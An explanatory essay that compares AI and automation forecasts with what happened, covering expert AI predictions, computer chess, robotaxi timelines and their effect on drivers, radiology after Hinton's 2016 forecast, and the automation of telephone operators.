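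Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting AI, and they attributed this to slow feedback. People become good at a task when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years must wait most of a career to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

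Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that they misread a column in the spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. As a result, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups, and the journalist Darrach counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

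The finding about how far ahead the predictions were partly held up. Armstrong sorted the predictions again by occupation and found that 36% were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This tendency seems to be concentrated among people working specifically on general AI, for whom the share was 54%, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

The data had other problems. For AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Forecasters before and after 2000 still gave dates a similar number of years ahead, though the six earliest predictions were unusually optimistic. Surveys also tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, as we would expect if people with exciting forecasts are keener to publish them. Muehlhauser adds that about 70%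 of the entries came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews.

If people keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away, their delay factors fall as its arrival gets closer, even if they don't get better at forecasting. If it arrives in 2040, the prediction has a delay factor of 4 when made in 1960 and 1 when made in 2020. The early failure is therefore no reason to multiply the later forecast by four.

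### What changed after the chess match

Deep Blue's victory caused little disruption to professional chess. HackerNoon's *machines that play deep blue* notes that no human can now play the best programs on equal terms, yet people still compete with one another for the world title, and professionals use the programs to prepare. Spectators and sponsors pay to see people play, so a stronger machine doesn't replace a grandmaster the way accounting software can replace a bookkeeper. The thirty-year delay probably made little difference to players' jobs, because a computer champion in 1967 would not have removed the audience for human chess either.

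People expected the larger consequences of computer chess to come from what it revealed about intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s thought the principles behind great chess would be the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. If so, a machine that mastered chess would soon master much else. There was already evidence against this, since some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

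Deep Blue's abilities were even narrower. Its chips contained circuits laid out as a chessboard, and its thousands of features described pawns, kings and rooks. None of this could help it understand a sentence or recognise a face. Chess had seemed a good test because people need general abilities such as planning and judgement to play it well, but the IBM team found a way to win without them.

Michie had explained in 1973 why chess might be the wrong test. People notice how hard chess is because most of them play it badly, but they overlook how hard it is to move around a room or put parts together by hand because, after a lifetime of practice, "every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks". He compared flying to the Moon with walking to the tobacconist. The Apollo spacecraft's computer could rely on a few equations because its surroundings were simple and predictable. Someone walking to the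 shop might find the door locked, the stairs blocked or the weather bad, and no programmer could list every possibility in advance.

The chess forecast was wrong about both the date and what would follow. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, about thirty years late, but a machine that could do most human work did not appear soon afterwards. A forecaster who had predicted the correct date in 1957 would still have been wrong to expect one.

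Much less prestigious programs had already affected business. In the early 1980s companies began using expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists to a narrow task. Muehlhauser cites a textbook account of one called R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders. By 1986, eleven years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

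## Self-driving cars

Between 2012 and 2019, carmakers and technology companies repeatedly gave dates for the arrival of self-driving cars. Many of these predictions are specific enough to check against what happened. Driverless taxis now carry enough passengers for researchers to study whether they affect human drivers.

### Dated predictions from 2012 to 2019

In January 2018 Rodney Brooks published his own dated forecasts and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. For comparison, he also tracks 20 predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of the 20 were due by then and that none had come true.

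Several of the predictions below come from Brooks's posts. *AGI Has Been Delayed* (Brooks, 2019) collects claims by Elon Musk of Tesla and by Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project (now Waymo) and later ran the start-up Aurora. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) covers Musk's promise of a million robotaxis, and Brooks (2023) covers Ford.

If a forecast names only a year, the table measures to the end of that year. For unresolved forecasts, it measures to November 2026, with two exceptions. For Musk's forecasts, it measures to January 2026, when Brooks last scored them. For Urmson's 2018 forecast, it measures to the end of 2025, the date of a worldwide count by the International Energy Agency. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites that count.

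| Forecaster | Claim | Made | Due | Outcome | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | September 2012 | September 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Urmson, Google | Driverless cars so plentiful that his son won't need a licence | March 2015 | 2020 | Not yet | at least 2.0 |
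| Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" | December 2015 | December 2017 | Tesla's paid taxis still carried a human monitor | at least 5.0 |
| Ford | A driverless car on the market | August 2016 | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | at least 1.9, perhaps never |
| Urmson, Aurora | Tens of thousands of vehicles on the road | March 2018 | 2020 or 2021 | About 8,000 robotaxis worldwide | at least 2.0 |
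| Musk, Tesla | One million robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | None in 2020 | at least 3.9 |
| Urmson, Aurora | Small-scale deployments within five years | April 2019 | April 2024 | Waymo's public launch in October 2020 | 0.3 |

Some of these forecasts were closer to hopes. In his 2015 talk, Urmson said his elder son was 11 and that his team was committed to making sure the boy never got a licence. He said the 2020 or 2021 date was what Aurora's partners would like to see. By 2019 he expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years.

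Musk kept renewing his forecast. In 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. In July 2020 he predicted full autonomy that year, and in December he predicted it for 2021. Doubling the two-year wait he forecast in 2015 would have moved the date to the end of 2019, and tripling it to the end of 2021, but both dates were years too early.

### How the factor depends on the milestone

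The delay factor for Urmson's 2015 hope depends on which of several events it could refer to. The table keeps his forecast date and deadline and changes only the milestone. The last row uses S&P Global's projection that robotaxis may not overtake human ride-hailing drivers in the US until about 2041. Gridwise (2026), a company that analyses gig drivers' earnings, cites this projection.

| Milestone | Reached | Delay factor |
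|---|---|---|
| First public rides with nobody in the driver's seat | October 2020 | 1.0 |
| Service in ten US cities | Between January and September 2026 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Half of US ride-hailing trips | Not yet | at least 2.0, or 4.5 if S&P is right |

The dates in the second row come from two counts of Waymo cities. Brooks listed five at the start of 2026, and Compton (2026) reported 14 on 2 September in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

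Brooks doesn't accept even the first row, because he thinks a car that sometimes needs advice from a person is not driverless. Waymo's cars near Phoenix had remote overseers in 2020, and the company would not say whether each overseer watched more than one car. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed requests for advice came every few miles.

California's figures suggest requests for remote assistance are now much rarer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. The count may leave out requests that didn't make the car stop. But at that rate one person could help many cars, so the service is much closer to the original promise than a taxi with a remote driver would be.

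The definition also affects Brooks's own score. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he was using a service in San Francisco that, he wrote, looked and felt like one. If that service counts, the delay factor on his date is at most 0.5, so he was too pessimistic. If its reliance on remote help disqualifies it, his forecast still holds, and what the executives predicted still hasn't happened.

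### Whether the experts were too optimistic

Brooks calls the industry's 2017 predictions wildly overoptimistic, but Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, remembers the experts of the time as less optimistic than that. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed with him.

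He lost, since only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. He had put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. He now thinks 30 to 40% would have been reasonable given what he knew, and that 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%. The tenth city qualified in 2026, which gives his original date a delay factor of about 1.4.

Most experts and technology workers Christiano consulted thought 50% was too high, including three who worked on self-driving cars and said it seemed crazy. He thinks people who remember wild optimism are relying on company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. A high valuation doesn't require investors to expect success. If a successful robotaxi company would be worth $200 billion, a 20% chance of success justifies a price of $40 billion. Headlines rarely include a probability.

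His evidence has limits too. He was recalling conversations from seven years earlier, and someone looking for people to bet against will mostly remember those who disagreed. Some of the executives also gave definite dates, and Ford and Volkswagen spent $3.6 billion on Argo, the venture they later closed, so vague headlines can't explain all of the apparent optimism.

Both accounts can be right, because they describe different people. Executives were speaking to investors and customers, while Christiano's contacts were giving private odds. A delay factor based on Brooks's list is therefore suitable for discounting a company's promises, but it would be too large for a forecast from an engineer with nothing to sell.

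Christiano also made a new forecast in 2023, with a median of two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. Waymo passed that mark between January and September 2026, so the delay factor was between 1.0 and 1.3. When he made the forecast, the first services were running, and he could judge how quickly companies were adding cities.

### What caused the delay

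Driving is mostly easy, but a car without a driver must also handle rare situations, which come up often because there are so many kinds of them. Brooks wrote in 2021 that companies were struggling even with some fairly ordinary parts of city and motorway driving. He describes a later incident outside his house, when a delivery lorry was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep, narrow street. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past the load, and each time he walked towards the car to make it back up. It eventually turned around, probably after a remote worker redirected it.

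Solutions that work for a few cars can also fail for a large fleet. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm. This had worked during small power cuts, but on 20 December 2025 a large one hit San Francisco, and the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service.

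Christiano concludes that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than test results suggest. But he warns against assuming that the need for reliability will delay every other use of AI as much as it has delayed self-driving cars. A driver makes a long series of quick decisions and can't take back a mistake, whereas a software engineer can test code before anyone uses it.

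Proving that the cars are safe takes time as well. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a robotaxi were equally dangerous, the chance of seeing no deaths in N million miles would be e^(−0.012N), which falls below 5% at about 250 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 50 years. Waymo's California fleet would need just under two years at its current mileage. Minor collisions are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner. Hubbard reports 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data, though the regulator counts even the slightest contact.

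Some companies ran out of money before they got that far. Brooks reported in January 2023 that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 32 cars in its San Francisco service and was losing $5 million a day. Waymo's finances are still weak. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that the division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that loss came from the division's other businesses.

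Empty driving adds to the cost. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles that quarter had no rider aboard. S&P estimates that robotaxis need a price near $1 a mile to be profitable at scale. At that price and with that share of empty miles, each mile driven would bring in about 52 cents. The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that running a private car costs as little as 77 cents a mile. A robotaxi can spread its purchase price over many more miles, but it also needs cleaners, depots and remote staff.

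Accidents can undo years of progress. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a person, and a Cruise car then dragged them. Cruise was not entirely open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service that year and shut it down in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that authorities ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets over traffic jams, interference with emergency crews and injuries. Waymo kept operating there, but in 2026 it stopped using motorways for more than two months.

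Companies also need permission for each new area. According to Money.bg's *Хиляди съкратени на Запад карат за Uber. Роботакситата започват да ги притискат*, New York's governor dropped a plan for robotaxi trials outside New York City after unions and drivers objected.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

In September 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and provided about 500,000 rides a week, according to The Daily Upside. California accounted for about 357,000 of the weekly rides. In late October the company added nearly 250 square miles to its service area within a week, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

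Waymo's ridership has grown more slowly than its service area. Its annual rides tripled to 15 million in 2025, and in February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 a week. It planned to reach a million a week by the end of the year, but by September it had achieved only about a sixth of the planned increase. Its Californian rides that month were 50% higher than a year earlier, which is fast growth for most businesses but well below the previous year's rate.

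Chinese companies probably run much of the world's robotaxi fleet outside Waymo's. The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in roughly 20 cities at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Waymo had about 1,800 in August 2025, according to an estimate that Brooks cites, and its American competitors had few. Two Chinese operators, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, are also expanding abroad.

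Tesla began 2026 far behind. It had started its Austin service with 30 cars and a safety monitor in each front passenger seat. Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of 2025, then said the fleet would double, which would mean 60 cars. Amazon's Zoox offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

### What has happened to drivers

In June 2026, Waymo already had about 15% of ride-hailing bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to estimates by the data firm YipitData cited in Darth Sahara (2026), *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. Human drivers didn't necessarily lose that much business, since some passengers might not otherwise have taken a ride.

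Gridwise compared drivers' records from five robotaxi cities with national records. In the robotaxi cities, human drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32% in a year, compared with 2.56% nationwide. In Los Angeles, they fell by nearly 10%. Gross hourly pay rose by about 2% nationally but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

The extra decline of 2.8 percentage points is small, equal to about two trips a week for a driver who made 80. Robotaxis may not have caused all of it, because seasons, local conditions and changes to the apps' software also affect trips. But the comparison ends in 2025, and Waymo has grown since. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, October 2026) reports a newer Gridwise analysis, in which Los Angeles drivers were working less and earning less overall since Waymo's arrival. Total earnings fall when people choose to work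 fewer hours, so this doesn't by itself show that hourly pay fell.

Some drivers describe much larger losses. In CBS News' *Atlanta Uber drivers say Waymo robotaxis are cutting into earnings*, one estimates that his income has fallen 10 to 30%. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half* quotes others who say theirs has halved. Waymo is unlikely to have caused losses on that scale across the city. It had only about 36 cars there in August 2025, and Atlanta was not one of the three cities where Gridwise found lower hourly pay. The drivers also complain about pricing software and rising vehicle costs, which would reduce their income even without robotaxis.

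Self-driving cars have probably replaced few full-time jobs so far. If a full-time driver makes 80 trips a week, Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides across 15 cities would take about 6,000 drivers. Uber alone reports 300 million trips a week worldwide, including deliveries. The Daily Upside concludes that large-scale job losses have not yet begun, though it cites a George Washington University study estimating that a full transition would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76%.

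Self-driving cars still need human workers, but for different tasks. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former drivers who now clean and service the cars. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open.

Lorry drivers have seen even less change. Brooks recalls that in 2018 people feared the drivers' jobs were about to disappear, but Aurora did not begin driverless freight runs in Texas until 2025, and then only on a small scale. The US has about two million heavy-lorry drivers.

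### A stretch nationally, a faster change in some cities

In 2018 Urmson gave the same date for the start of deployment and for tens of thousands of vehicles, which allows a rough test of whether the delay was a shift or a stretch. Public driverless rides began on time, in 2020, but five years later the world had only about 8,000 robotaxis. Because growth was slower than forecast, the delay was closer to a stretch. Its causes fit this pattern, since a company meets new road conditions and needs new permits each time it expands.

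The slow pace should help drivers as a group. S&P expects robotaxis to provide about 10% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and about half by 2041, a rise of about 3.6 percentage points a year. If enough drivers quit each year anyway, companies could replace them with robotaxis without pushing many others out.

Individual cities can change faster than the country as a whole. Waymo had no paid service in Los Angeles before 2024, and by June 2026 it had 15% of bookings, a gain of six or seven percentage points a year. That is roughly twice the rate S&P projects nationally, and a driver with a family and a car loan can't easily move to another city.

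There is little sign that anyone used the extra years to prepare drivers. In July 2026, eleven years after Urmson's talk, drivers in Atlanta were still asking companies and politicians for basic protections. Uber responded with a publication advocating a "phased, hybrid transition" that preserves workers' earnings. New York's governor postponed the problem by dropping the trials. The clearest preparation was for emergencies, as Waymo trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars.

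Meanwhile, people kept becoming drivers. One of the Atlanta drivers used to be a graphic artist, and Money.bg reports that thousands of laid-off technology workers now drive for Uber and Lyft. If robotaxis replace most drivers, people who lose other jobs will no longer have this work to fall back on.

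## Radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Their work looked easier to automate than driving because the images are already digital and hospitals hold millions of them with written reports attached. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists.

### What Hinton said

Hinton made his remark about radiologists at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. *Is the singularity near*, a page on a website about MRI scanning, quotes it more fully than most sources. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was obvious that within five years deep learning (the training of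 large neural networks on examples) was "going to do better than radiologists". He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

Many retellings leave out the ten years, but Hinton repeated both dates to a magazine writer, so he included the longer one deliberately. A user of the radiology forum AuntMinnie copied out the writer's profile.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would do the diagnostic task, but his advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors would order, which were outside his expertise.

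The table gives the delay factor for several readings, counting ten years from 2016 to 2026. It uses CheXNet, which looks for pneumonia, and RADAR, which reads abdominal scans. The next part describes both systems.

| Reading of the forecast | Outcome | Factor on five years | Factor on ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats radiologists on one finding in one type of image | CheXNet, 2017 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
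| AI beats most radiologists on many findings in one type of scan | RADAR, 2026 | about 2 | about 1 |
| AI beats radiologists on medical images in general | Not yet | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Radiologists no longer read scans | Not yet | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Hospitals need so few radiologists that training can stop | Not yet | at least 2, perhaps never | at least 1, perhaps never |

### How well AI reads images

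Narrow programs beat radiologists in tests very early. In 2017, CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But a program's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals, which may use different equipment. Developers also tend to leave blurred images and ambiguous cases out of the training data, so the programs do best on the easiest cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

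Doctors may also use a program differently in a clinic than in a trial. In the 1990s companies developed software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and it helped in early trials. In a later study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a group without them found 68%. Many of the first group seemed to assume that an image without marks was clear.

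RADAR is the strongest recent evidence for broader ability. Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a Chinese university hospital published it in *Science* in September 2026. It checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings, whereas most earlier programs looked for one. Il Fatto Nisseno's *Salute* (2026) reports that RADAR's developers trained it on 424,911 examinations and that it reached an average AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.776 for the best competing model of its kind. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. RADAR scored 0.895 at eight outside centres, a much smaller drop than many earlier programs had.

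The developers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, who read the scans of 300 patients. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that RADAR did better on average than 23 of them, including eight of the 11 senior radiologists. When the radiologists used RADAR, their sensitivity (the share of real disease they detected) rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%.

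This is good evidence that AI can match specialists on a difficult type of scan, but weaker evidence about hospital practice, where radiologists also use the patient's history and laboratory results. Qazinform's *Alibaba's AI detects cancer from CT scans* notes that DAMO Academy intends RADAR for research only and wants prospective studies, which follow new patients, before doctors rely on it.

General-purpose AI models started further behind but have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 hard cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that a newer model got more than half right two months later.

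The second version of the test, in 2026, used 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model was almost level with the radiologists. But the main score also depends on confidence. A confident correct answer earns full marks, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758. For example, a reader who answers every case with full confidence and gets 60% right would score 400. A reader who confidently gets half right and answers "I don't know" to the rest would score 1,000, and would be much safer to leave unsupervised with patients.

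Other tests have found similar weaknesses. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real cases and found that the models stopped reading an image at the first abnormality. They chose cases with features known to mislead AI, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. According to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the general-purpose models tested failed all 70 papers of a mock British radiology exam. Harrison.Rad 1.5, a specialised model, did better, but its developers wrote the report and have an interest in the comparison.

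### How widely hospitals use it

By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026). Radiologists use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports, but they still make the diagnoses.

AI devices cover less of radiologists' work than their number suggests. Mousa found that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. She cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI in 2024. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. AMA (2026), the American Medical Association's survey of doctors in all specialties, found that 81% used AI, most commonly to summarise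 research and write up notes.

### Jobs, vacancies and pay

American hospitals are short of radiologists. Mousa reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, though inflation of more than a third over that decade accounts for most of the increase. According to The Decoder, the Mayo Clinic had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and now has over 400, who use more than 250 AI models. Eadicicco cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

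Some reports group radiologists with other staff. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage at 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about radiologists.

Rising employment also doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. An ageing population needs more scans, and hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI. But these figures rule out the large fall in demand that would have justified closing the training programmes in 2016.

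### Why better image reading hasn't cut jobs

A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. They also supervised examinations, taught, and discussed results with other doctors. If AI shortened reading by 30.7%, as RADAR did in its trial, it would save about 11% of such a radiologist's time. Assuming that the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would need the same number of radiologists if they did about 12% more scans. Even if AI did all the reading, they would need the same number if they did 56% more.

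The calculation looks much worse for radiologists who work remotely and do little besides read scans. If a radiologist spends 90% of the day reading and AI takes over all of it, the number of scans would have to rise tenfold for the remaining work to fill the same hours.

Doctors order more scans when the results come faster. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more on CT within a year, but no radiologists lost their jobs. In the US, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, though other improvements in scanning also contributed to this rise.

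AI detection software can also slow radiologists down because they have to check every alert, according to Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). For example, a Spanish radiologist says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that the software often flags a nipple on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour.

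The law and insurance also favour a human reader. The FDA lets companies sell assistive software if it performs as well as existing products, but a doctor must read the scan and sign the report. Developers of software that works alone must also show that it rejects any image it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few such products, checks eye photographs for diabetic damage, and only in adults not already diagnosed with that damage. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Many insurers therefore cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed. According to a Spanish radiologist quoted by Xataka, European law also requires a radiologist to supervise diagnostic AI.

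Payment rules influence which tools spread. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for the mammogram software in 2001, and radiologists earned $7 more for each screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms, even though large studies had found no benefit. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. In a 2026 report summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), the data company MedScout concludes that payment still determines which AI tools spread, and that hospitals buy them to handle more scans with the staff they have.

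### What Hinton says now

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

He went further in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had overlooked the extra scans that cheaper reading would bring, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student, a radiologist who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

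Hinton's 2025 defence works for image reading, which is improving more slowly than he expected, but not for his advice about training, because the number of radiologists has gone up. A delay factor can correct a forecast's date but not a mistaken assumption about how the technology affects jobs. Doubling his five years gives 2026, the year RADAR beat most of the radiologists in its trial. But a medical student who used the same rule to predict when radiology jobs would disappear would have avoided the field and missed a record number of vacancies.

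### Whether the job losses are only late

Some hospital managers think AI could already replace many radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a reply written by a company that sells radiology software. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim by David Lubarsky, another hospital chief, that AI is right 99.97% of the time on low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan. But a program that called every scan normal would be right on all of these. To judge whether a hospital could do without a human reader, we'd need to know how many abnormal scans the software misses.

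The better argument for late job losses is that AI keeps improving while the legal barriers hold. Most programs used to look for one finding, but RADAR looks for 146. The best general-purpose models scored 30% on a hard test, and about a year later the best ones nearly matched radiologists on its successor. If regulators and insurers then accepted software that works alone, the barriers would have postponed the change without slowing it, and it might happen faster than Hinton expected.

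Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and takes their strong employment as reassuring for other jobs. However, their employment would look just as strong today if the losses were ten years away. Most of the employment figures also come from 2025 or earlier, before RADAR.

Mehr News' *پیش بینی آینده رادیولوژیستها باوجود هوش مصنوعی* summarises three scenarios for radiologists in 2035, written by Jan Beger, Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten. All three assume that AI will handle more routine work by itself, but they differ on how many radiologists hospitals will employ. In the optimistic one, demand for scans grows faster than each radiologist's output. If the number of scans grows by 4% a year, for example, hospitals will need fewer radiologists only if the radiologist's time per scan, including work other than reading, falls by more than 3.8% a year.

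The first sign of late displacement would probably be regulators clearing software to report common scans without a radiologist, and insurers agreeing to cover it. Hospitals would then leave posts empty before dismissing anyone, so advertised vacancies and starting pay would fall before total employment did. Remote radiologists who only read scans would probably be affected first.

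## Telephone operators and the speed of replacement

Telephone operators show what happens to workers once a machine takes over most of an occupation. Radiologists have kept their jobs so far, and robotaxis have replaced few drivers, so neither case shows this yet. In 1920 most American callers still spoke first to an operator, usually a young woman, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Automatic exchanges, which let callers dial the number themselves, replaced operators so slowly that some still connected local calls until 1978. Their case therefore tests whether slow replacement protects workers.

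### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

The automatic exchange dates from March 1889. AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). AT&T's last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, switched to dialling on 4 June 1978.

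AT&T knew about automatic switching all along and began testing it in 1902. But its billing, prices, equipment and customer relations had developed around the operators, so the company had to adapt both the machines and the business before they worked together. Even then, automatic switching paid only in large markets. A network of N telephones has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 5,000 for 100 telephones and 50 million for 10,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, while small towns had little to gain from replacing it.

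In 1940 Congress heard a warning that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". If "a few" means five years, the delay factor is 7.6, even though 60% of Bell telephones already had dials when the warning was given.

The number of operators kept rising for the first decade of automation because the telephone network was growing so fast. Census figures in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) imply that the telephone industry employed about 127,000 women as operators in 1920 and 175,000 in 1930, when 32% of Bell telephones had dials. By 1940 the number had fallen 20%, to about 140,000. Private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and offices employed another 36,000 women by then, up from about 20,000 in 1930.

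### Comparing cities and following operators

AT&T's regional companies converted one city or exchange at a time, often for reasons that had little to do with local jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing to estimate the effects. They dated the switches from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940, usually for all subscribers at once.

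To measure the effect on young women starting work, they compared the change in each city's census figures after its switch with the change in similar-sized cities that had not switched. If the share of young women with jobs rose by three percentage points in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. This method works only if employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the switch. Their employment rates had moved together in the decades before, which supports that assumption.

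Following individual operators was harder, because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census entries to their relatives' pages. They traced about 27,500 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. They could trace only about 17% of the operators they looked for, so they weighted the results to make the sample more representative.

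### Operators who already had the job

The table shows how much a city's switch to dialling changed an operator's chances ten years later, in percentage points. The ranges come from two versions of the comparison.

| Age before the switch | Still a telephone company operator | In any paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 | −3 to −4 |
| 21–25 | −7 to −8 | about −3 |
| 26 and over | −12 to −14 | −7 to −8 |

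Older operators lost the most, and more than half of those displaced were no longer in paid work. The effects on whether younger women worked were smaller and less certain, and for those aged 21 to 25 they could be due to chance.

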